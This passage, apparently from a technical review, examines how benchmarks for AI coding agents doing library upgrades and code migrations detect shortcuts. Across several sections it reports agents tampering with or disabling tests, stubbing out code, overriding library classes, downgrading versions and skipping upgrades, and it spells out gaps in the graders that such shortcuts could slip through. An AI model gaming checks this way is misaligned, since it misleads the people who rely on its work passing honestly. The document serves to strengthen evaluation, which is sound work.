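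The stub and the logged exception would pass this check because both keep the method's name and signature. To find them, an evaluator has to compare what the method does before and after the migration. The evaluator can narrow the search by looking for methods whose bodies have shrunk to a single `return` and for new `catch` blocks around calls to the upgraded library. Running mutation testing on the original program can also show, before the migration, which methods an agent could stub without failing a test.

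### Starting the application

Some missing code shows up as soon as somebody tries to run the program. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) makes starting the program a separate stage of grading. Its tasks move a Java application between three frameworks, Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus, which is a bigger change than a version upgrade. Experts wrote each of 34 applications in all three frameworks, which gives 204 tasks. The agent's version must compile, then start in a container within a time limit and signal that it is ready, before the behavioural tests run.

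Many applications compiled but did not start. On the 29 smaller applications, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, given written guidance for each pair of frameworks, had the highest test score, passing 15% of all tests. In its 174 attempts, 87% of the applications compiled and 61% started, so about three in ten of those that compiled did not start. Across all five agents, only one migrated application passed all its tests.

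In some of the start-up failures, Spring found no qualifying bean of the requested type, the same kind of error as in ddd-leaven-v2. On the five larger applications, missing components, database problems and class-loading errors together caused 20% to 39% of each agent's start-up failures. A compile-and-test check can miss these failures, especially if the tests replace the real components with mocks.

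A start-up check probably wouldn't have caught the fault in ddd-leaven-v2 itself. The application was already running and handling events when it failed to find the saga, so someone would have had to place an order to see the failure. A start-up check would probably also miss the bicycle shop's stub, which does no harm until someone opens the overdue list.

On the smaller applications that Pavuluri and colleagues tested, network and infrastructure problems made up between 33% and 62% of each agent's test-stage failures. In a typical case, the application listened on port 9080 while the tests called port 8080, and the program may have worked apart from the port. The study didn't measure shortcuts, and the low scores it reports don't imply that agents removed 85% of the behaviour.

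Libraries are harder to check because most of them have nothing to start. May and colleagues think their FreshBrew dataset may lean towards libraries, frameworks and plugins, so a start-up stage would add little for many of its projects. The list of public functions is more useful for those.

Even after an application starts, the tests that follow may be too lenient to detect missing code. For example, ScarfBench has a test that fetches share prices from DayTrader, a stock-trading application. The Spring version of this test skips itself if the address returns "404 Not Found", so an agent that had deleted the feature would cause a skip instead of a failure. The skip should still lower the score, because Pavuluri and colleagues divide the number of passed tests by the number expected.

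The other test, in the Quarkus version, buys shares and accepts any resulting page that contains the word "order", "confirmation", "error" or "buy". A stub that answered every purchase with an error message would pass. The written specification requires a purchase to reduce the customer's balance by the price of the shares plus a $24.95 fee, but the test never checks the balance.

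## Held-out tests that fail unless the upgrade is done

A project's own tests may hardly use the library that an agent is upgrading. In *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2022) compared the library calls that 521 well-tested Java projects could make with the calls that happened while their tests ran. On average, a project's tests covered 58% of calls to direct dependencies and 21% of calls to transitive ones, which are libraries used through another library.

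A test can also run a library function without checking what it returns. Hejderup and Gousios made 1,122,420 artificial library updates for 262 projects by planting simple faults in library functions that the tests ran, such as replacing a plus sign with a division sign or `>` with `>=`. On average, the test suites detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones.

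These rates exclude faults in code that the tests never reach. If a suite covers 58% of direct calls and detects 47% of the faults there, it detects about 27% of the faults across all direct calls (0.58 × 0.47). This is a rough estimate because the two averages come from different sets of projects. Real updates also tend to change more than one operator, which could make their faults easier to detect.

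Hejderup and Gousios also built a tool, Uppdatera, that compares the code of two library versions and warns if the project can reach anything that changed. It found 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in transitive ones. In 22 real updates proposed by Dependabot, it found three conflicts the tests had missed. However, it raises more false alarms, because it can't distinguish a harmless rewrite of a library function from a harmful one.

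*AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (Singer, September 2026) describes an automated dependency upgrade that passed Spotify's safety checks in 2026 and then failed in production, which affected listeners. Spotify's system changes code across nearly 3,000 production services and merges most automated changes without human review once they pass these checks. The company is now strengthening its safeguards, making changes easier to undo, and scheduling automated changes for hours when the responsible team is at work. Singer doesn't explain what went wrong or whether an AI agent made the upgrade, so the case shows only that an upgrade can pass checks despite a serious fault.

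To find out whether an agent really upgraded a library, an evaluator needs tests that give different results with the old and new versions. DepBench takes such tests from upgrades that developers have already finished.

### Splitting a finished upgrade into three patches

Luo and colleagues collected 4,660 merged pull requests that Dependabot or a similar bot, Renovate, had opened and that people had then added code to. If the bot's version change had been enough, nobody would have needed to add anything. They split each pull request into three patches, mostly by file path:

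- The version change, *m*, contains the edits to build files and lock files.
- The code repair, *c*, contains the developers' edits to the program.
- The test change, *t*, contains the edits to tests, fixtures, mocks and expected outputs.

The agent receives *b*, the repository before the upgrade, and an instruction naming the upgrade. It has an hour to change the version and repair the code, and it never sees *c* or *t*. The grader then applies *t* to the agent's repository, installs the dependencies, builds the project and runs the tests.

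The agent can read the library's documentation online, but the sandbox blocks the project's own repository and the original pull request. Luo and colleagues also removed later commits from the Git history. A model could still remember the developers' solution from its training data, because the pull requests are public.

The upgrade of js-wacz from glob 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 makes a compact example. The version change, *m*, replaces one version number with the other in the build file and the lock file. The code repair, *c*, changes two lines:

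```javascript
// Before
import glob from 'glob'
for (const file of glob.sync(path)) {

// After
import { globSync } from 'glob'
for (const file of globSync(path)) {
```

The test change, *t*, makes the same switch in the test file, which also uses glob to count files.

### The four conditions

Luo and colleagues write *r* ⊕ *p* for repository *r* with patch *p* applied, and Ω(*r*) for the result of installing, building and testing *r*. A candidate becomes a task only if all four of these conditions hold:

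1. Ω(*b*) = pass
2. Ω(*b* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *t*) = fail
3. Ω(*b* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t*) = pass
4. Ω(*b* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t*) = fail

A "fail" can be a compilation error, a crash or a failing test, but not a fault in the grading machinery. For js-wacz, the four repositories look like this:

| Repository | glob version | Program uses | Tests use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.1.0 | `glob.sync` | `glob.sync` | Pass |
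| Upgrade without the repair | 10.3.3 | `glob.sync` | `globSync` | Fail |
| Upgrade with the repair | 10.3.3 | `globSync` | `globSync` | Pass |
| Repair without the upgrade | 8.1.0 | `globSync` | `globSync` | Fail |

The first condition excludes projects that were already broken, where a failure might have nothing to do with the upgrade. The second stops an agent from passing with the bot's edit alone. In js-wacz, changing glob from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 breaks the program because its old import doesn't work with the new version. The third shows that the task has at least one solution, since the developers' repair passes.

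Under the fourth condition, Luo and colleagues keep a task only if the developers' repair fails the tests when the dependency stays at the old version. This catches agents that skip the upgrade. For example, an agent that rewrites js-wacz exactly as the developers did but leaves glob at 8.1.0 will fail the tests, because that version has no `globSync` to import. The condition also removes many pull requests whose tests check an ordinary bug fix, since such a fix would usually work with either version.

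The bicycle shop could not be a DepBench task because its migration needs no code repair. That leaves *c* empty, so conditions 2 and 3 describe the same repository, which can't both fail and pass. An evaluator could still borrow the idea of a held-out test that fails unless the upgrade is done. The test could read one of the JSON texts with a duplicate key that Gson 2.14.0 rejects, and expect an error. Gson 2.10.1 would raise no error, so the test would fail even if the agent had shaded the old library or copied its source into the project. MigrationBench's two version checks miss both workarounds.

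### Scores and failed runs

Of the 4,660 candidates, 203 met all four conditions: 68 in JavaScript's npm and yarn, 65 in Maven, 40 in Go, 20 in Rust's Cargo and 10 in Python. Luo and colleagues gave ten configurations one attempt at each task. Each configuration combined a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools. The table shows how many tasks each configuration solved.

| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
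|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 70 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | Not tested | 84 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 | Not tested | 57 | 53 |

The best configuration solved 49.3% of the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.5% to 56.1%. Sixty-five tasks remained unsolved in every configuration. These scores are somewhat dated, since Luo and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, to label the failures. The harness made a large difference, with GPT-5.5 solving 30 more tasks in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code.

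The ten configurations failed 1,262 of their 2,030 runs. The labels that models gave these failures are only roughly reliable, but they show which configurations had which problems.

The label "no upgrade attempted" covers any run that left the old version in place, whatever the reason. Of the 154 runs with this label, 113 came from OpenCode, which produced less than a third of all failed runs. GPT-5.5 had 24 runs with this label in OpenCode and between one and three in each of the other harnesses. A fault or an early stop in the harness is therefore a more likely cause than agents choosing to keep the old version as the easiest shortcut.

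Test tampering was more evenly spread, with 4 to 12 cases per configuration. It appeared in 7.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's failed runs, 6.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 3.9% of GPT-5.5's. Luo and colleagues applied this label only if the agent had decisively weakened or bypassed a test, so ordinary test edits don't count.

Nobody has published a similar analysis of the 768 passing runs, where any successful shortcuts would be. A simple start would be to check whether those runs still use the old library version.

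### Two upgrades that agents got wrong

The ArcadeDB task, with its changed overflow behaviour, shows how a project's existing tests can mislead an agent. The task upgrades TinkerPop, the software behind the Gremlin query language, from version 3.7.4 to 3.8.0. The held-out test checks that overflow raises the new exception and that the sum still works if the program explicitly asks for a larger integer type.

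GPT-5.5 failed this task in both Codex and Copilot CLI. In each run, the agent overrode `NumberHelper`, the library's arithmetic class, with a local version that kept the old result. The project then declared TinkerPop 3.8.0 but lacked its new overflow behaviour.

A dependency-tree check would have accepted this, since the new version was installed. Restoring the original tests would have been a worse check, because the old overflow test passes with the override and fails after a correct migration. The agents probably saw that test fail and thought they had broken something. Their repair would have been right if the task had been to preserve all behaviour, and only a test written for the new version could show that it was wrong here.

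Luo and colleagues describe one other case in detail, the upgrade of the GitLab client from version 0.161.1 to 1.2.0 in a Go project called renoglaab. The same two configurations left a helper function that converted the client's new `int64` identifiers back to `int`, the type the old client used. The held-out test required a list of `int64` values, so both runs failed.

The client's own migration guide allows what the agents did, although Luo and colleagues treat it as an incomplete migration. Under the guide, developers can either change their code to `int64` or convert the values to `int`. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, Go's `int` also has 64 bits, so the conversion loses no information. The project's developers chose one option and their tests then required it, but an agent that couldn't see those tests had no way to know which to choose. Changing the type everywhere is tidier, but this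 looks to me more like a difference in style than a failed upgrade.

### Passing without the upgrade

The fourth condition tests only one repair with the old version, the developers' own. To guarantee that no agent can pass without upgrading, Ω(*b* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *t*) would have to fail for every code change *x* that leaves the old version in place, and nobody can test every such change.

The GitLab task may have such a gap. The developers' repair can't compile with the old client, because it passes `int64` values to functions that accept only `int`. But an agent could keep the old client, convert each identifier to `int` before calling it, and convert the results back to `int64`. This would pass if the held-out tests check only the project's own functions. An agent could also reverse the override in the ArcadeDB task by keeping TinkerPop 3.7.4 and making its arithmetic throw the new exception.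 Either workaround would take more effort than changing the version number, but training can reward it if it succeeds more often.

The conditions also leave out the simplest case, an agent that changes nothing. Its repository would be graded as *b* ⊕ *t*, the old program and old library with the new tests, and none of the four conditions requires this to fail. In js-wacz it does fail, because the new test file imports `globSync`. But if the developers had counted the files without glob and had only reorganised some test data, the untouched repository would pass. All four conditions would still hold, because the old program would still break with glob 10 and the repaired program would still break with glob 8.

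This is a particular concern for the 47 tasks where developers changed only fixtures or test setup. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 solved 34 of them (72%), compared with 66 of the other 156 (42%). The difference is probably because these upgrades are easier. This configuration seems to have nearly always tried to upgrade, since only one of its failed runs in the whole benchmark was labelled "no upgrade attempted". Some of the difference could still come from passes without a real upgrade.

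A fixture can also be a good test of an upgrade. If a library changes how it writes data to disk, the tests may need only a new data file. Luo and colleagues considered whether the tests distinguish a repair from no change, but they don't report how many do. Adding Ω(*b* ⊕ *t*) = fail as a fifth condition would ensure that the tests fail on the untouched repository, and would take one more test run per task.

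Another possible gap is in the tests that *t* doesn't touch. Luo and colleagues describe adding the held-out patch to the agent's repository, but don't mention restoring the other test files. An agent might therefore pass a new feature's tests while skipping an older test that its changes broke. In the Maven tasks, the agent also has to edit `pom.xml`, where it could set Maven to ignore test failures, and Luo and colleagues don't specify whether the grader would detect this.

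### Rejecting honest solutions

The GitLab case shows one way a correct upgrade can fail, and mocks can cause the same problem. In the 29k project's move to version 4 of OpenAI's SDK, the held-out mock copies only the parts of the new client that the developers used. An agent that got the same answer through another part of the SDK could fail because the mock lacks that part.

Sometimes the tests check something unrelated to the library. Luo and colleagues give the example of a project that raises its own version number after an upgrade and has a test for that number. An agent has no reason to raise it. Luo and colleagues use the four conditions to screen out such cases, but all four can still hold if the developers' patch contains both the new version number and a repair that needs the new library.

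Some of the 65 unsolved tasks may therefore be unfair rather than hard. The tasks that no GPT-5.5 configuration solved had an average of 76.3 changed test lines, compared with 36.7 in the tasks that all four solved. A bigger upgrade needs more test changes, but more test changes also make it more likely that the tests require a choice the developers made and the agent couldn't guess. Reviewing a sample of failed patches by hand would help separate these explanations.

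Every DepBench task also depends on an upgrade that developers have already merged, so the benchmark leaves out abandoned upgrades, which may include some of the hardest. The method is also hard to use on new work, because a team that asks an agent for an upgrade usually has no finished version to take tests from. Someone would have to write the tests from the release notes before the agent starts.

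### BBCBench's tests and version check

*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this dependence on finished upgrades. Its benchmark, BBCBench, has 100 tasks in Python and JavaScript where a library keeps the same functions but changes what they do. For 29 tasks, the solution comes from maintainers who had adapted their own projects, and another 11 tasks come from TimeMachine-bench. For the other 60, Chen, Bi and colleagues found a documented change in a library, looked for projects that used the affected function, upgraded the library themselves, and applied the documented fix.

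One task involves hubot-coffeepoll, a chat plugin that picks three coffee shops for people to vote on. It calls `_.sample()` from lodash, a JavaScript library, to get three random items. In lodash 3.10.1 the call returns a list of three, but in 4.17.21 it returns only one item, whatever number is passed. The program still runs, but its list of coffee shops is empty and six tests fail. The fix is to call `_.sampleSize()` instead.

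The agent starts with the new library already installed and is not allowed to downgrade, remove or replace it. When the agent finishes, the grader keeps the agent's changes to the program, discards its changes to test files, and adds the test changes from the known solution. The grader then checks the library version separately and runs the complete test suite. This prevents an agent from passing by imitating the new behaviour with the old version, which DepBench allows, provided that the program uses the installed library and not a copy.

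Chen, Bi and colleagues ran each task three times with two inexpensive models. Without extra help, Qwen3-Coder passed 49.7% of its runs and GLM-4.5-Air passed 60.0%. In about two thirds of the failed runs, the agent never identified the library function that had changed. The researchers then gave the agents a library call that returned something different after the upgrade, along with the related parts of the library's code changes. This raised the pass rates to 58.0% and 67.3%. The library call alone raised them only slightly, to 51.3% and 62.7%.

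The study doesn't report how often agents tried to downgrade. Its category for runs that broke the rules also includes syntax errors and covers only runs where the agent had found the right function. Chen, Bi and colleagues call their pass rate an upper bound on correct repairs, because the tests don't cover every behaviour. A wrong repair can pass in DepBench for the same reason.

BBCBench includes only upgrades that make at least one test fail, so it is better for testing repairs than for showing what ordinary tests miss. It would exclude an upgrade that silently changed only untested behaviour, like that in much of the code Hejderup and Gousios studied.

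### DepBench's criticism of BeyondSWE

Luo and colleagues designed DepBench partly in response to *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, of which 178 are migrations from 120 repositories. (Luo and colleagues give the number of migrations as 120, which is the number of repositories.) In the migration tasks, the new library is already installed, and the agent has to adapt the old code to it. The best configuration, Codex with GPT-5.4 and a prompt that encouraged web searches, solved 48.6% of the migrations.

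Luo and colleagues found that some of these tasks may not be migrations. Their example is a pull request in openbench, a tool for evaluating language models. BeyondSWE labels it as a migration, but its main changes reorganise the code for multiple-choice questions and fix how the tool scores answers. They also object that BeyondSWE bases its task descriptions on the original pull requests, so the descriptions may reveal parts of the solution, such as the name of a replacement function.

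Chen, Meng and colleagues took precautions against both problems. Four software engineers checked that each task was a genuine migration, and a language model rewrote the descriptions to remove details of the solution. The benchmark also requires some tests to fail before the developers' patch and pass after it, in five runs. Luo and colleagues name only one mislabelled task, so it isn't clear how common the problem is.

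The requirement that tests go from failing to passing can't detect this kind of mistake, because an ordinary bug fix also meets it. DepBench's fourth condition can detect it, because if the openbench patch also passes with the old library, the upgrade didn't cause the failure and the task should be removed.

BeyondSWE grades the agent's work more strictly than DepBench does. It moves the agent's patch to a fresh container with the new library installed, so downgrading the library in the agent's own environment has no effect. It also restores all test files before running them. The table compares the safeguards that each benchmark describes.

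| Safeguard | DepBench | BBCBench | BeyondSWE migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs the new version | The agent | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| What happens to the agent's test edits | The held-out patch goes on top | Discarded | Discarded |
| Protection against downgrades | Tests that need the new version | Separate version check | Fresh container with the new version |
| Developers' repair must fail with the old version | Yes | No | No |

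An evaluator could combine these safeguards fairly easily. DepBench's four conditions help choose suitable tasks before any agent runs, and the evaluator can check the version and discard test edits after the agent finishes. Discarding test edits is safer here than in an ordinary migration check because the held-out patch already contains the test changes that the upgrade requires.

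## Auditing the finished repository and searching for differences

In SWE Refactor Bench, Hong and colleagues compare each submission's behaviour with that of the original program, which still runs, and separately check whether the migration happened. Unlike DepBench, the benchmark doesn't need a finished migration as a source of tests.

The agent works alone for 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, in a container without internet access. It has the original repository, the tools for both the old and new stacks, and an instruction. Hong and colleagues keep the grading questions and tests in a separate container image that the agent never sees. They also squash the repository's Git history into one commit, because an old log may describe a past migration. At the end, they collect only the source files and rebuild everything, so the agent can't benefit from a compiled copy of the old program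 left in a build folder.

### Three stages and one score

In the first stage, the migration audit, a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) reads the original and submitted source and answers five to ten questions about the task. One task is to rewrite cmark, a C library that parses Markdown, in Rust. Its eight questions include whether the build still compiles any C, whether the submission links a prebuilt copy of the original, and whether the code under test is also the code that runs by default. The model answers each question three times independently, and the majority answer counts. It must cite evidence that somebody else can check for a "fail" verdict, and a submission that fails one question fails the whole audit.

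The second stage is a fixed test suite. Hong and colleagues ran the original programs and recorded their answers, which gave 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks. A submission has to pass every check for its task. To test the suite, they grade the original program against its own recordings and build the task only if it passes every check.

In the third stage, six coding agents get an hour each with both source trees to look for an input on which the old and new programs behave differently, a method called differential testing. Five have an assigned area, such as a set of web routes or the installed files, and the sixth may look anywhere. An agent must hand in a test that passes on the original and fails on the submission, not just a written report, and the result must repeat three times.

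The score for one submission is

*S* = 1[audit passed] × 1[every fixed check passed] × (0.4 + 0.6 × *s*/6).

Each bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the number of verifying agents that found no difference. A submission that passes the first two stages scores 0.8 if four of the six verifiers find no difference, and still scores 0.4 if all six find one. Hong and colleagues call a migration accepted only if *s* = 6.

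The audit multiplies the rest of the score instead of adding to it, because an untouched repository would get full marks on every other stage. If each stage were worth a third of the marks, the unchanged original would fail the audit but pass every fixed check and give the verifiers no differences to find, scoring 0.67. A real migration with one wrong answer in the fixed suite would get nothing for that stage, so it could score at most 0.67 and never beat the untouched repository. Giving the audit more weight would create another problem. If it were worth 70% of the marks, a rewrite that got every answer wrong would score 0.7. With multiplication, the untouched repository and the all-wrong rewrite both score zero.

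### Where the 520 runs stopped

Hong and colleagues ran eight models at various effort settings, 26 configurations in all, once on each task.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Not migrated, and failed at least one fixed check | 150 |
| Not migrated, but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Migrated, but failed at least one fixed check | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every fixed check, but a verifier found a difference | 60 |
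| Accepted | 28 |

A benchmark with only the fixed test suite would have counted 118 successes. Thirty of those had not migrated, and the verifiers found failures in 60 of the other 88. That leaves 28, or about one in four of the 118.

The 30 unmigrated runs came from seven of the eight models, so the problem is not limited to one model. The runs cluster by task. Nine came from an 803-line upload server in Go, where the agent had to replace the routing library gorilla/mux with Go's built-in router, and five came from cmark.

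Far more runs did the migration but broke something. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed them all. Across all 520 runs, 18 missed exactly one check. Four models that moved a web application from Vue to React all failed the same check. The original application sends a visitor from `/` to `/#/`, while the new versions leave the visitor at `/`, which breaks existing bookmarks and shared links.

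The differences that only the verifiers found are more obscure. ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, chooses between two upload handlers by reading a request's `Content-Type` header. The original cuts the header off at the first space or semicolon. One migrated version cut it off only at the semicolon, so a request with an extra space in the header reached the wrong handler. The task's author hadn't known about this detail when writing the fixed suite.

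One of the 20 tasks is to move the build of Gson 2.10.1, the bicycle shop's old library, from Maven to another build tool, Gradle. Thirteen runs passed the audit and all 2,669 fixed checks, but the verifiers found differences in all thirteen. The task's average score implies that about five of the six verifiers found a difference in a typical submission. Hong and colleagues think build migrations do well on fixed checks because they leave most of the program's code alone.

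### Copies, wrappers and the cmark transliteration

The audit has to distinguish four kinds of submission. The first is the original C file copied with a new suffix, and the second is a thin Rust wrapper around the old C code. Both pass every behavioural test. The third is a partial rewrite, in which some functions are new and others still call the old code. It can also pass, because the old functions still give the right answers. The fourth is a genuine rewrite that behaves incorrectly. The audit should accept it and leave the incorrect behaviour for the tests to catch.

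One submission for the cmark task was harder to classify. Claude Opus 5 delivered a library written entirely in Rust that passed all 4,184 fixed checks and seven of the eight audit questions, but failed the one on whether Rust was really the implementation. The submission reproduced the C program statement by statement, with the same names in the same order and the same manual memory management, in Rust's `unsafe` code, where the compiler's usual memory protections don't fully apply. The judge answered "fail" all three times, citing particular lines. In total, five of the 26 cmark runs passed every fixed check, and all five failed the audit on this question alone.

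This submission seems to meet Hong and colleagues' own condition for a migration, because Rust builds the library and the C is gone. They reject it because the point of moving to Rust is memory safety, and a transliteration gains none. A maintainer could reasonably reject the work for that reason, but that is a judgement about the quality of the new code, and "is Rust the implementation?" is an odd question to use for judging quality. A team that wants the memory handling redesigned should say so in the instruction and then audit for it specifically.

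### How far to trust the judge

The judge's three answers agreed on 3,405 of 3,536 questions (96.3%). The other 131 have a disproportionate effect on the results because a run fails if it fails any one question. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 35 had at least one question that passed by two votes to one. If a single dissent had been enough to fail a question, 305 runs would have passed.

Unanimity shows only that the verdicts are repeatable, because a model can misread a file the same way three times. To test accuracy, Hong and colleagues asked two software-engineering researchers from outside the project to judge 156 runs from six tasks, using the same questions and without seeing the model's verdicts. The model and the researchers agreed on 140 runs (89.7%, with a kappa of about 0.80).

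When the judge disagreed with the humans, it was usually too strict. It rejected 14 of the 89 migrations that the humans considered genuine (16%) and accepted two of the 67 that they did not (3%). Neither of those two was accepted in the end, because one run failed the fixed suite and four verifiers broke the other.

Twelve of the 14 strict errors did not affect the score, since those runs would have failed the fixed suite anyway. The other two runs had passed every fixed check, so they are among the 30 counted as unmigrated. Fifteen of those 30 came from the six tasks in the comparison. The humans therefore considered two of the 15 to be real migrations, so 30 is probably a slight overcount.

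The comparison has two weaknesses. Each researcher judged different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people would agree. The researchers also worked from the judge's questions, so their agreement with the judge can't show that the questions were good. On cmark, for example, the human reviewer differed from the judge on only one run, and so rejected at least four of the five transliterations. This is evidence that the judge applied the question consistently, but not that the question was fair.

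Too much strictness is a known problem with model reviewers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that a model that judges code without running it may infer requirements that don't exist or predict failures without evidence. Asking the model to cite a file and line for every "fail" should help, because a person can then check the code and overrule the verdict if it's wrong.

Hong and colleagues also checked for favouritism, since the judge was one of the models under test. It passed 57.1% of the submissions from GPT models and 72.5% of the rest, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own model family.

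### How much the verifiers find

Verifiers that broke a submission took a median of 17 minutes. How often they succeeded depended heavily on the model. Two of the six verifiers used Claude Opus 5 and broke 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 submissions. The other four used weaker models and each broke between 21.6% and 26.1%. Without the two strongest verifiers, the benchmark would have accepted 46 migrations instead of 28.

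The weaker verifiers were still useful, because four submissions were each caught by a single weaker verifier and no other. But an evaluator with a limited budget would do better to use one strong verifier than several weak ones. An acceptance rate also means little unless the panel is named, because a stronger panel would accept fewer of the same submissions.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) gives separate evidence that agents can find faults that a prepared test suite misses. Agents wrote 33,671 behavioural tests for 40 programs. The researchers planted faults in some of the original programs only after the agents had finished, so the agents couldn't have written tests to target them. The researchers then ran both the agents' tests and an existing benchmark's hidden tests. Of the 36 faults that compiled, the agents' tests detected 12 that the hidden tests missed.

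Hong and colleagues acknowledge that surviving all six verifiers doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. Each configuration also tried each task only once, so small gaps between configurations could be chance, such as the gap between Claude Opus 5's five accepted runs at its second-highest effort setting and three at its highest. The tasks also come without reference solutions. The original program passes its own recorded checks, but nobody has shown that a program on the new stack can pass them all and survive the verifiers. It's therefore hard to tell whether the 13 tasks with no accepted run are very difficult or impossible.

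### Three audit questions for the bicycle shop

Unlike these rewrites, a version upgrade keeps the language and most of the code, so an audit can't treat unchanged code as suspicious. The bicycle shop's correct migration, for example, is two edits to `pom.xml`. The audit question that the cmark transliteration failed has no useful equivalent for version upgrades.

The separate veto does carry over, and so do narrow questions with cited evidence. Much of the audit doesn't need a model, because the Java version in the class files and the versions in the dependency tree are exact and cheap to read. A model is worth its cost for what those checks miss, such as copied source, a shaded JAR, or the local class that two agents used to restore TinkerPop's old arithmetic. For the bicycle shop, an evaluator could give it these three questions:

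1. Does the repository contain or load any Gson code older than 2.14.0, including copied source, renamed packages and JAR files? Name the file.
2. When staff start the program in the usual way, does it run on Java 17 and write rentals with Gson 2.14.0, without relying on any option that is set only for tests? Cite the start-up command and the code that writes the rental.
3. Has any edit made a test easier to pass on Java 17 than it was on Java 8? For every changed expectation, cite the documented change that requires it.

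The first is based on the cmark questions about leftover C and prebuilt copies. The second is based on the cmark question about the default path and would catch an agent that put `--add-opens` only in the test settings. The third covers excluded tests, early returns and expected values copied from the new output.

None of the three would reliably catch the stub that returns an empty overdue list, because it leaves no old code behind and changes no tests. The search for differences would catch it quickly, because a verifier could enter one overdue bicycle in both programs and compare the reports.

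Such a search is easier to set up for an upgrade than for a rewrite from C to Rust. Both versions of the shop's program are in Java, so a verifier can often run the same test against the old one on Java 8 and the new one on Java 17. It can also compare more than the output. For COBOL programs migrated to Java, *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) compares the sections of code each program entered, the order of its calls to outside systems, and the final values of its variables. If the lost saga in ddd-leaven-v2 normally wrote to a database, comparing outside calls would have revealed that it was missing even though every test passed.

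*DiffTestGen* (2026) has a model write tests for the lines that a change touched, which saves effort when the diff is small. But a library upgrade can also break code that nobody edited. The chat plugin hubot-coffeepoll, for example, broke because its call to lodash's `_.sample()` stayed the same when lodash changed. A verifier for upgrades would have to cover every call to the upgraded library as well as the lines in the diff.

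The original program also serves as a baseline for the results. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) studied old PHP files and found that 83 of the originals were already compatible with the new version, while the best model's rewrites produced only 59 compatible files. Without that comparison, the model's 53.2% rate of resolved problems would have looked like progress. The study recommends reporting preserved behaviour, new faults and repairs separately.

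### Differences that the new version intends

The verifiers' rules need one change before anyone uses them on library upgrades, because they can reject a correct migration. Suppose a verifier gives the bicycle shop's program a customer record with a duplicate key, of the kind that Gson 2.10.1 accepts and 2.14.0 rejects. The test passes on the original program and fails on the migrated one, with the same results on every run. It meets all of Hong and colleagues' conditions for a counterexample, even if the migration was done correctly.

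Even for their own tasks, which avoid most of this trouble, they write a scope for the verifiers. The scope for cmark lists 15 areas where a difference counts and 11 where it doesn't. Those 11 include how data is laid out in memory and anything the original also gets wrong. For an upgrade, the second list would need to include every intentional change in the new version that could affect the program.

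An experiment at Meta suggests how much depends on that list. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that pass on the code before a change and fail after it. They filtered out likely false alarms, then asked engineers about 41 of the remaining differences. The engineers confirmed eight as bugs (19.5%), four of them serious. An evaluator that treated every one of those differences as a fault would have been wrong about 80% of the time. Bugs should make up a larger share of the differences in a migration, because most of the changes at Meta were presumably meant to alter behaviour.

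*Testora* (2025) tries to sort the differences automatically. It uses a pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion to judge whether the developers intended each difference. For an unintended difference, it returns a test that exposes the difference and an explanation. This method is less reliable for an agent's migration, because the agent may have written the description. An agent that broke the date format could describe the new format as an improvement. The evaluator should instead list the intended changes before the agent starts, based on the library's release notes and the task.

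Release notes leave things out, so some differences won't match anything on the list. For these, a verifier could write a few lines that call the library directly and run them with both versions of it. If the difference disappears, the fault is probably in the agent's work. If it remains, the library caused it, but the agent may still have needed to handle it. Lodash's maintainers changed `_.sample()` deliberately, but the coffee-shop plugin still needed a repair. Somebody has to decide whether users of the program should see the change.

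### Spotify's diff reviewer

Spotify has used a simpler audit on real migrations by its coding agent, Honk. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), the agent's work first goes through automatic formatting, building and testing. A language model then compares the diff with the original prompt and can veto the change. Spotify added this check because some agents went beyond their instructions, for instance by refactoring code or disabling flaky tests.

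Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed the agent's work about a quarter of the time. The agent corrected its work in half of those cases, leaving about one session in eight blocked. The most common reason for a veto was that the agent had done work outside what it was prompted to do. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's accuracy, so the number of correct vetoes is unknown.

Spotify had removed the judge by March 2026. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which two Spotify engineers, Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic, said early agents had commented out failing tests and downgraded Java to get a build to pass. The engineers found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes. As models improved, Spotify relied instead on verification steps in the prompts, which the speakers considered sufficient.

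Hong and colleagues' judge also erred mostly by being too strict, but this did little harm because most of the runs it wrongly rejected had other faults. At Spotify, each wrong veto held up a change that somebody wanted. The removal is good evidence that those vetoes were a serious problem, but weaker evidence that agents had stopped taking shortcuts, because Spotify hasn't published the rate of shortcuts before or after. The failed dependency upgrade that Singer describes doesn't settle this either, because nobody outside knows whether a reviewer would have spotted the fault.

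Spotify's judge also had less information, because a diff leaves out the code that an agent failed to migrate. If the agent updates nine of ten calls to an old interface, the tenth never appears in the diff. Hong and colleagues' judge reads both source trees in full and answers specific questions about them, whereas Spotify's gave a single verdict on whether a diff matched a prompt.

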